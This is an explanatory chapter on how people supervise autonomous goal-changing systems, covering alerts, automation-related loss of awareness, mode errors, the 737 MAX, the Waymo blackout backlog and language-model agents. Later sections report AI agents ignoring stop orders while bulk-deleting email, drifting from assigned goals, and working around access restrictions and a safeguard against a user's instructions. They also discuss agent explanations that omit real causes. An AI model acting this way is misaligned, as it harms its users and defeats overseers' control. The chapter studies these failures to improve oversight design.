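Even well-written reports can overwhelm an operator if there are too many. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) describe two programs they built to decide when to alert a human controller. One monitored hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and the other monitored a handful of cooperating robots.

They distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the user make a decision. The value of an alert also depends on the harm and benefit of interrupting her. If she is directing an ambulance, news of a minor delay may be useful but not worth an interruption. A reminder, on the other hand, may be well worth sending even though it contains nothing new. If the operator learns at 6:50 that the airport survey will finish late, she may have forgotten by 11:30, when she is about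 to speak to the relief pilot.

Wilkins and colleagues considered an exact calculation unrealistic because nobody can list every possible decision and its consequences. Their programs use rules of thumb to sort alerts into a few priority levels, each presented differently. The rules take account of the plan, what the user already knows, how busy she is, and the age and source of the information. When events are moving fast, the programs can show only the highest-priority alerts.

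Systems often send too many alerts as a situation gets steadily worse. Take the 12-kilometre survey in which mud halves the vehicle's speed from 6 am. If the software sends an alert every time the vehicle falls another 300 metres behind, the operator receives 20 alerts by ten o'clock, when two would be enough. The first, soon after six, would warn her that the vehicle will miss noon at its present speed. The second would come shortly before ten, because after ten a single vehicle could not finish on time even at normal speed. The delays between those two alerts don't change what she can do.

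Domain experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of the programs' alerts to be unwanted. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 per cent of alarms were false. The programs' low rate is encouraging, but it covers only the alerts they issued. A program could achieve it by issuing too few alerts, so a designer also needs to count the useful alerts it withheld.

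The survey team could reasonably start by distinguishing changes of plan from changes of goal. The software can record a new route to the same goal in the log. It can show a delay on the screen without a sound if it will still meet the deadline. If it drops, defers or replaces one of the operator's own goals, it should always report this visibly, however busy she seems. Otherwise, whether she finds out that the software has changed her mission would depend on its estimate of her workload.

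The right settings may also vary during a mission. Brooks (2017), in *Situational Awareness and Mixed Initiative Markup for Human-Robot Team Plans*, developed a language that lets designers specify, at particular points in a team's plan, what the interface should show and how the human and the software should share decisions. He tried it in simulation and with a large team of autonomous boats. In the survey plan, a designer could mark the call to the relief pilot so that the operator receives a summary of the airport survey just before it.

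### A shared map of goals

Carraway and colleagues propose a display called Goal Terrain, which organises the mission around goals. It shows each goal with its parts, the resources assigned to it, its deadline and the other goals that depend on it. When events depart from the plan, the display highlights the difference and updates the estimated chance of reaching each goal. It can also suggest alternatives, showing the outcome of each before its details.

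In their example, a scout team has to clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. Its one drone can watch for an ambush or search for a remote detonator, but not both. The display would show this as a choice between two goals and include how the choice affects the convoy.

On the survey team's map, the relief flight would depend on the runway report, which would depend on the airport survey. When the vehicle diverted to the office building, all three would change colour. GRIM's single measure of remaining uncertainty can show that a survey is behind schedule, but not that an aircraft is waiting for the result. A map also stays on the screen, so an operator who missed the message can still see the change.

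Goal Terrain is a concept with a rough drawing, and Carraway and colleagues leave its testing to future work. Its map also depends on the information people enter. If nobody has recorded that the relief flight needs the runway report, the map will show only that the survey is 20 minutes late.

### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

In a system with explicit rules, ordinary software can print the rule that triggered a goal change, such as "if possible survivors are detected and a search is permitted, search", along with the sensor readings that satisfied it. This record accurately shows why the goal changed, but the system may have misidentified what it detected. If it mistook warm boilers for survivors, the operator can see the mistake in the thermal image.

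When a system weighs several motives, the strongest one doesn't fully explain its choice. A display that shows only "saving resources" looks the same whether that motive won by a wide margin or a narrow one. Printing the scores of the chosen goal and the runner-up would show the operator how close the decision was.

A language model has no such rule to print. When the operator asks an agent why it left the airport, the model generates its answer as it generates any other text, from its training and the text it has received. The answer may match what determined the choice, but this isn't guaranteed. Reasoning that the model writes before it acts can influence the action, so it is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, though it may still leave out something that mattered.

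Suppose a language-model agent directs the survey vehicles and receives a forwarded message claiming that the airport has closed. It sends a vehicle to the office building and reports that it did so to help survivors. A developer can check this explanation by replaying the situation from saved records, with and without the message. In a hypothetical test, the agent diverts the vehicle in 80 of 100 runs with the message and in 15 of 100 without it, so the message made the difference in at least about 65 runs. If only 20 of the 80 explanations mention the message, about 45 or more omit a real cause, and the agent's account is seriously incomplete.

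This method can reveal only influences the developer thinks to remove. It also can't isolate a tendency that comes from the model's training, because there is no sentence in the input to delete.

Incomplete explanations also limit how far the results of the transparency experiments apply to language-model agents. In Mercado's study, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so students could use it to find the flaw. If an agent's explanation leaves out the forwarded message, the operator can't see what she would have questioned. If the explanation is also well written, it may increase her trust in a bad decision.

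The log for a language-model agent should therefore come from software outside the model. It should record the goal before and after each change, every input and tool result the agent received, and every action it took. The model's explanation belongs there too, with a label identifying it as the model's own account. The operator's report can draw on the same records:

| Line in the report | System with explicit rules | Language-model agent |
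|---|---|---|
| Was, Now | The goal record | A goal list that other software keeps outside the model |
| Why | The rule and the readings that satisfied it | The evidence received before the change, plus the model's labelled account |
| Expect, Unsure | The planner's predictions and known gaps in the data | Separate estimates where possible; otherwise the model's labelled forecast |
| Undo | A command that restores the old goal | A command that restores the old goal, plus a list of actions already taken |

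A developer can require the agent to change its goals only through a software tool that records each change. But the agent may start working towards something else without using the tool. Separate software can catch some of these cases by comparing recent actions with the recorded goal. If the goal is still "survey the airport" and the agent has spent an hour directing vehicles around the office building, the operator should receive an alert even though the agent has reported no change.

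## How the human's part fails

An alert that a vehicle is working towards the wrong goal helps only if the operator understands it, has time to respond and responds correctly. Even careful, well-trained operators fail at all three. Besides approving requests out of habit, they lose track of what the machine is doing, misread its mode, receive more requests than they can handle, and sometimes give it false information.

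### Losing track of the mission

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they understand and leave operators the situations they didn't know how to automate. Operators also get less practice, because the machine does the routine work, and they struggle to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong. When they have to take over, they need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run process plants often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

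Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a survey vehicle's wheels starts to drag and the software steers against it, the operator sees a straight track on her map until the software can no longer compensate.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, making anywhere from all of the decisions to none. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide alone. Those who had been less involved understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but were worse at working out what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them.

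In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each measure they calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no pattern. On average, τ was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to work manually, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The losses were most likely when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them, and a system that chooses its own goals is well past that point.

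These averages are less reliable than they look. Kendall's τ records only the order of the results, so a trivial loss counts as much as a disastrous one. The results also varied between experiments. As automation increased, awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, didn't change in four and rose in two.

Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Participants had better awareness and less work when the computer chose among the options, but they recovered worse from failures if it had also been carrying out the choices. People can therefore be aware of a situation without being ready to take over, and a designer who measures only awareness could miss the problem.

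Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that designers should draw their principles from direct study of complex workplaces. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies of partly automated cars as mixed on both workload and how often drivers look away from the road. The general warning still seems to me a sound default for designers, but a τ of −0.34 is not a valid basis for predicting how a particular control room will cope.

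The survey operator's trouble would start when she has to take over. Suppose the software has switched goals three times by ten o'clock, and then the Mission Manager crashes. She can see both vehicles on the map, but she may not know that one of them left the airport half surveyed because of smoke, or that the smoke has since cleared. She could easily send it back over ground it has already covered.

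Keeping some decisions for the operator should help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left weapon release to them than when it did everything. Survey software could similarly plan routes but let the operator choose between surveys. She also needs regular practice at taking over, preferably in simulated failures that she doesn't expect. The vehicles should be able to wait safely for several minutes after a handover, so that she has time to catch up before making a decision.

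### Misreading the machine's mode

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine interprets commands or responds to events. Suppose the survey vehicles have a "directed" mode, in which they wait when something blocks their goal, and an "independent" mode, in which they may choose another goal. An operator who believes a vehicle is in directed mode will take a stationary icon to mean that it is waiting for her, but if the vehicle is actually in independent mode, it may be about to leave.

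Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem among airline pilots in the 1990s. In one study, 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through situations that tested their understanding of its automation. Most could operate it in ordinary conditions, but many didn't fully understand what it would do in unusual ones, and they sometimes lost track of the active mode. This was partly because the software could change modes without a command from the pilot, such as when the aircraft reached a target altitude or approached a speed limit. A pilot could therefore remember every command he had given and still be wrong about the current mode.

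Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The same control set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on its mode. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have come down nearly four times as fast as the crew intended.

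Mode errors can also develop slowly. *On Your Watch*, an article about automation on ships, applies Sarter and Woods's "going sour" pattern to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. In this pattern, a small trigger leads to poor coordination between people and machines, and the gap between where the crew think they are and where the machine has taken them grows unnoticed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the trigger was a loose antenna cable. The satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by those estimates, so the ship appeared to be on course. It ran aground about 34 hours later, some 17 miles from where the crew thought it was. The error had grown by only half a mile an hour on average, which is hard to notice on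 a display that looks normal.

The receiver did show a small code for its new mode. A clearer display would have helped, and so would comparing the receiver's position with an independent source, such as the ship's other positioning system. For the survey team, software could compare each vehicle's reported position with landmarks in its camera images. Designers can also reduce the number of modes and require the operator to confirm before a vehicle enters one that lets it change goals.

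### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious recent case involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that had one fixed function and did not choose or change goals. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle acceptably at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a sensor indicated a high angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

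Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control column. But if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor on the captain's side was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered them less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS, the system making these movements, in the pilots' manuals or training, and the investigators concluded that this made it harder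 for the crew to understand what was happening and respond properly. They also found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to such a fault were wrong, though consistent with industry guidelines.

Another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and reached their destination. So the fault was survivable, but a crew had to recognise it from its effects while dealing with several other warnings.

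Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent airlines a description of the symptoms and the procedure for dealing with them. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it enough by hand. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to the repeated MCAS activations. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a part but objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Telling operators that a function exists is necessary, but it may not be enough if the remedy is difficult to carry out under pressure.

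Boeing changed the software before the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in the United States in 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator.

The repeated activation matters most for goal reasoning. Suppose the operator cancels a search of the office building because the warm shapes are boilers. Five seconds later the camera detects the same shapes, and the software formulates the same goal. She might have to cancel it all morning, and the vehicle would leave if she missed it once. The goal memory should therefore keep a rejected goal with the evidence for it, and the software should propose the goal again only if it has new evidence.

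### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator who understands every vehicle can still have too many of them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of the limit in 2003, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before she can leave it again. If each vehicle runs for ten minutes after two minutes of attention, she can attend to five others while the first one runs, so she can handle six in total.

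Suppose a fleet has 200 vehicles, and each needs 30 seconds of an operator's time whenever it asks for help.

| | One request every two hours | One request every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the whole fleet | One every 36 seconds | 40 a minute |
| Fan-out | 240 vehicles per operator | 10 vehicles per operator |
| Operators fully occupied | 200 × 30 / 7,200 = 0.83 | 200 × 30 / 300 = 20 |

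In the quiet case, one operator appears to be enough, with a sixth of her time to spare. But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, and their lengths vary widely around the 30-second average, standard queueing theory gives the average wait for a free operator as

30 × 0.83 / (1 − 0.83) = 150 seconds.

At the unrounded figure of 5/6, a vehicle would wait two and a half minutes on average for half a minute of help. A second operator would cut the wait to about six seconds, but each operator would then be idle more than half the time, and a manager who tries to eliminate that idle time will get long queues.

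Fan-out also leaves out the time the operator needs to understand each new situation. If she spends 30 seconds reading the map and watching video before every 30-second answer, the quiet fleet needs 1.67 operators instead of 0.83. Cummings and Mitchell added such delays to the estimate, along with time in the queue and time lost because an operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Their predictions of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of the time lost to not noticing.

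The more dangerous assumption is that vehicles need help independently of one another. A storm, a software update or a failed radio mast can make them all request help at once. If requests suddenly rise to one per vehicle every five minutes while two operators are on duty, the fleet sends 200 requests in the first five minutes and the operators answer 20. About 180 vehicles are then waiting, and the last of them will wait another 45 minutes. Even 20 operators on duty would have no spare capacity, so any random bunching of requests would create a backlog.

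### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis sent a surge of requests to remote agents on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer.

Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in confirmation requests from its cars created a backlog during a power cut. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

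In a later filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began failing around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and agents took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

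Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary causes, so it doesn't show how many cars were stuck in the queue. Waymo didn't give the number of requests or the distribution of waiting times, so an outsider can confirm that there was a backlog but can't measure it.

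The effect on emergency services is also uncertain. The filing mentions two cases in which first responders had to move a car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that earlier that month, Waymo's representative had told the commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The two figures may differ because a stalled car can obstruct a fire engine without anyone having to move it.

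Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, as in the invented fleet above, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 140 requests a minute, or one from each car about every 21 minutes. If 829 cars each asked every five minutes, they alone would need 83 agents. The real demand may have been much lower, since the 829 cars weren't all in the area at the same time. The actual length and usual frequency of requests aren't public. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation critical of the industry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer.

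Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This seems right about the queue of requests, though the rule that made the cars request help was a design choice. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

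Waymo's own remedies address the demand for answers. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces the number of requests about dark signals. Software also alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner than they did in December. Both measures are sensible, but they depend on the company having recognised this kind of surge, and the next may have a different cause, such as flooded streets.

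A more general approach is to group requests that have the same cause. If smoke drifts across the airport and ten vehicles send requests about whether to continue, the operator should get one request about the smoke, listing the affected vehicles. The system should also put urgent requests first and keep waiting vehicles out of junctions. A designer can test this before deployment by simulating requests from every vehicle within the same minute.

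### Wrong answers from remote staff

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a prompt but wrong answer to a query it had sent. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car, which had no passengers, was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to stop. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

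A driverless car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is investigating this case together with similar ones in Austin and has not yet determined the probable cause.

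Remote guidance doesn't explain the whole problem. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an earlier software defect that could let cars stopped for a school bus start again before the bus turned off its signals. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, before the Austin incident. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The published evidence doesn't show how many of the violations involved a remote agent's answer.

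It isn't known why the agent said no. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the agent might have had no US driving licence or might have received outdated images over a slow connection. Neither looks especially likely. About half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the one-way delay for its US centres is typically 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out for much longer than that. An unusually slow connection could still have played a part, as could an obscured view, haste or the sight of other traffic driving past.

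Loss of awareness may also contribute to errors like this. Waymo says its remote agents respond to specific requests rather than monitoring cars continuously. An agent therefore hasn't seen how the situation developed before a request arrives, and has to judge it from whatever the car sends. The survey operator would be in a similar position if she had to tell a vehicle she hadn't looked at for an hour whether a road was clear.

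Waymo also says that its cars can reject an agent's advice, and all seven companies that replied to the senator's office gave similar assurances. This protection is weakest when the car is unsure what it is seeing, which is when it most needs the protection. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but if it asks whether a bus's signals are active because it isn't sure, it lacks the information it would need to reject a wrong answer.

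The car could still weigh a human agent's answer against its own observations. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents correctly answer whether they are 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active 900 times, and agents wrongly say no in 45 of them. In the other 100 stops, they correctly say no 95 times. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32 per cent, are wrong. Relying on a "No" alone would be a poor choice when the car could instead wait half a minute for the bus to leave.

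If the car asked a second agent and drove on only when both said no, the share of wrong answers would fall to about 2.4 per cent, assuming the agents make mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake, so the second agent should have a different camera view, or at least not see the first agent's answer. Second opinions also add to the queue, which is a reason to reserve them for answers that could put someone in danger.

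The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two facts, and an agent may answer "No" because either one is false. The answer then in effect lifted a legal restriction, although nobody had asked the agent to do that. If the survey operator has banned vehicles from the runway while aircraft are landing, a vehicle that needs to cross should show her what it can see and ask whether she will lift the ban. It shouldn't cross just because someone answered "No" when it asked whether an aircraft was there.

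## How the machine's part fails

An operator who reads every report and answers every question correctly still depends on the software to detect events, interpret them and follow her instructions. A mistake in an early step is often the hardest to notice, because the later steps can all work properly and still produce the wrong result.

### Deviations that nobody reports

In the underwater test described earlier, the control software never reported to the goal-reasoning program that the vehicle had strayed off course. The Naval Research Laboratory's researchers cite this test as a reason to give such vehicles more robust ways of choosing goals. That would help a vehicle respond to a problem it has detected, but it wouldn't have helped here unless the program had also received some sign of trouble.

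The same failure can occur on land if a survey vehicle estimates its position by counting wheel turns. On wet grass, the wheels may turn at the expected rate while the vehicle barely moves. The control software then reports the progress the plan predicts, so the goal-reasoning layer finds no discrepancy, however large the error becomes. The operator may notice only that two measurements disagree, for instance if the reported distance is a kilometre but the camera still shows the same hangar.

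One remedy is for the control software to report how uncertain its position estimate is. If the error can grow by 5 metres for every minute without an independent position check, the vehicle could be 100 metres from its estimated position after 20 minutes. A runway monitor that normally takes over at 35 metres would then have to take over at 135. The goal-reasoning layer can treat uncertainty above a set limit as a discrepancy, even when the estimated position matches the plan. It should treat a missing report the same way.

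### Sound rules and false causes

Aha describes the explanation for a discrepancy in goal-driven autonomy as only a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, a sensible rule can still produce the wrong goal.

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, failed in a similar way on Lion Air flight 610. Lowering the nose is a reasonable response to a high angle of attack, but MCAS had no explanation step and acted on a faulty sensor's readings as if they were correct.

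Even a system that looks for causes can make this mistake if it ignores how common each cause is. Suppose that in 100 surveys an underwater vehicle encounters a hostile vessel's sonar once and similar sonar from fishing boats five times. If it attributes all six to hostile vessels, five of its six retreats are unnecessary, even though the rule "retreat from a hostile vessel" is reasonable.

A wrong explanation can also affect how the system handles later events. Aha describes a method that may explain a surprise by revising the system's assumptions about its starting situation or its models of other agents. The system can learn these revised models and use them to interpret similar events. If it wrongly concludes that fishing boats in one bay are hostile, it may avoid the bay on later missions too.

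The best way to detect a false explanation is to check whether its other expected consequences appear. If the survey vehicle's wheels are turning but its reported position stays the same, it may be stuck in mud, or its positioning receiver may have failed. Its camera view should barely change if it is stuck, but should change as it moves if the receiver has failed. The software can keep both explanations and check the camera before it chooses a goal. When there is no time to check, it can choose an action that is safe in either case, such as stopping. It should also record which explanation each new goal depends on, so that it reconsiders the goal if it later rejects the explanation.

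### Thrashing

A system thrashes when it changes goals so often that it finishes none of them. A log with many started goals and few finished ones is a more reliable sign of thrashing than frequent changes alone. The Tactical Battle Manager, for example, changed its goals often and still won most of its simulated battles.

Thrashing can happen even when every measurement is accurate. In the earlier example based on M-ARTUE's formula, a survey vehicle chose between surveying the airport and recharging. If *u* is the urgency of saving resources and the other values stay the same, the scores are:

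- Survey: 0.29 + 0.2u
- Recharge: 0.03 + 0.9u

Suppose *u* rises from 0 when the battery is full to 1 when it is empty. The two scores are equal when *u* is about 0.37, which means the battery is about 63 per cent full. The vehicle heads for the charger when the battery falls below that level and leaves again once the charge is just above it, so it would spend the day driving back and forth with its battery near 63 per cent.

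A commitment threshold prevents this by requiring a new goal to beat the current one by a set margin.

| Required margin | Leaves the survey to recharge | Leaves the charger to survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 63% | Above 63% |
| 0.2 | Below 34% | Above 91% |
| 0.3 | Below 20% | Never |

With a margin of 0.2, the vehicle works for a long stretch between charges. With a margin of 0.3, it works for longer but then stays at the charger, because the survey's score never exceeds the charging score by more than 0.26. It would leave only if the operator's order became more urgent. A margin that is too large can therefore prevent the vehicle's work as effectively as thrashing does.

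The threshold also makes the system slower to take a better opportunity or respond to danger. Designers should exempt changes prompted by hard constraints, agreed emergencies or the operator's own updates. For other changes, they can set the threshold according to what switching actually requires, such as the drive back to the airport.

Another option is to limit how many times the system can change its goal in an hour. Once it reaches the limit, it keeps its current goal and asks the operator. Such a limit would have stopped the office assistant that postponed one meeting almost 50 times.

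### Lost instructions

A language-model agent can lose a constraint when its conversation grows too long and the surrounding software replaces older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent continues without that limit.

Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to delete or archive but not to act until she approved. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that the setup had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began running commands to delete emails in bulk.

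Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then sent three increasingly urgent orders to stop over the next three minutes. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it and end the program there.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue. Her account is plausible and the screenshots support the main events, but they don't include the summary the agent was working from. Compaction could have removed the original instruction, but it doesn't explain why the agent continued after new orders to stop. The software may have held those orders in a queue while the agent was running commands, or the model may have received them and carried on. A log of what text the model received, and when, would settle this.

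The lost instruction and the ignored orders need different remedies. Software outside the model can store the operator's constraints and insert them in full after every compaction. An enforced block on deletion would protect the emails even if that failed. An order to stop should go to software that can end the run, instead of being left in the conversation and relying on the model to act on it.

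Instructions can also lose their influence while they are still in the text the model reads. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training a model to remember them helped it keep to its limits for longer. An operator may notice the problem when an agent that has regularly asked for approval stops asking.

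### Goal drift

An agent may also drift gradually from its goal while the instruction is still available. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different shares, so every purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

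The researchers then applied pressure towards the other goal. The models received news of more successful competitors, emails from dissatisfied investors and employees, and distracting technical questions. Once a model began to drift, it also received news praising its new direction. None of these messages told it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift as

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test,

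where φ is the share of the available money that the model invested in line with its goal. If a model invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift was 0.2. They counted any negative result as 0.

After 30 trading quarters, models given a plain statement of the profit goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. The generally more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. A stronger instruction to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every model.

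The stronger instruction was less effective when the models had to switch goals. In this test, they pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a step towards reducing emissions, then had to recognise that the first phase was over and change their behaviour. The longest runs exceeded 90,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. The models drifted more when the first phase was longer. Drift also appeared more in their omissions than in their actions, as they often bought the right new shares but kept the wrong old ones. Similarly, a survey operator who checked only an agent's new commands could miss a vehicle that the agent had left working on an abandoned goal.

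Arike and colleagues tested whether drift came from the growing distance between the instruction and the model's current work. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. But when they kept the incoming messages and replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, though, and the researchers treat it as only suggestive.

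In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the investment task with newer models, and almost all of them resisted the original pressure. When each model instead took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the correct goal but didn't pursue it fully.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a written rule, such as to favour speed over repeated security checks. The code contained comments against the rule, ranging from friendly tips to warnings from supposed auditors. The agents were much more likely to break a rule in response to comments favouring security or privacy than comments favouring speed or convenience, although one model showed the opposite tendency.

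| Test | Length | Kept to the goal or rule | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues: change of goal | Up to 64 quarters, then 10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost completely | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and especially GPT-4o mini |
| Menon and colleagues: original pressure | 30 quarters | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o mini |
| Menon and colleagues: taking over a drifting run | 30 quarters, then 10 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash; Claude Sonnet 4.5 in part |
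| Saebo and colleagues: speed rule, security comments | 12 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5; Grok Code Fast 1 in nine of ten runs | GPT-5 mini, in every run by the ninth task |
| Saebo and colleagues: privacy rule, usefulness comments | 12 tasks | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |

Both 2026 studies used small samples, with ten runs for most tests. The results also depended on the setting. In a second task, Menon and colleagues had models order patients in an emergency room, and most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The instruction was to put insured patients first, so "drift" meant treating the sickest first. The scores measure departure from an instruction, not harm, and many people would prefer the drift in this case.

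OpenAI and other companies have released newer models since these studies, so the rankings are out of date. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the follow-up, ordinary pressure no longer caused large drift in most models.

Two other findings seem safer to rely on. The first is that pressure works best when it appeals to values that training has instilled. Arike and colleagues found this for messages about being helpful, harmless or honest, and Saebo and colleagues found something similar for security and privacy. The second is that a faulty record can mislead a model that performs well from a fresh start. Neither finding is certain to apply to current models, but a designer can guard against both problems with little effort.

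If an agent has spent the morning sending vehicles to the wrong building, replacing it with a better model may not be enough. The new model should receive the operator's original goal and a checked account of where the vehicles are, but not the old agent's transcript. Its instructions should also cover work already under way. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini kept fully to its goal only when its instructions explicitly required it to reinvest its existing shares as well as its new money.

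### Exceeding the authorised scope

An agent that keeps its goal can still exceed its authorised scope to reach that goal. OpenAI described two such cases in July 2026, both involving an internal model designed to work alone for long periods.

In one case, a user told the model to share its results from a public benchmark only in an internal channel. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions for participants to publish their results. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up. In the other case, the model had to solve a problem and tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a safeguard stopped it, it looked for a way around the safeguard and said so openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

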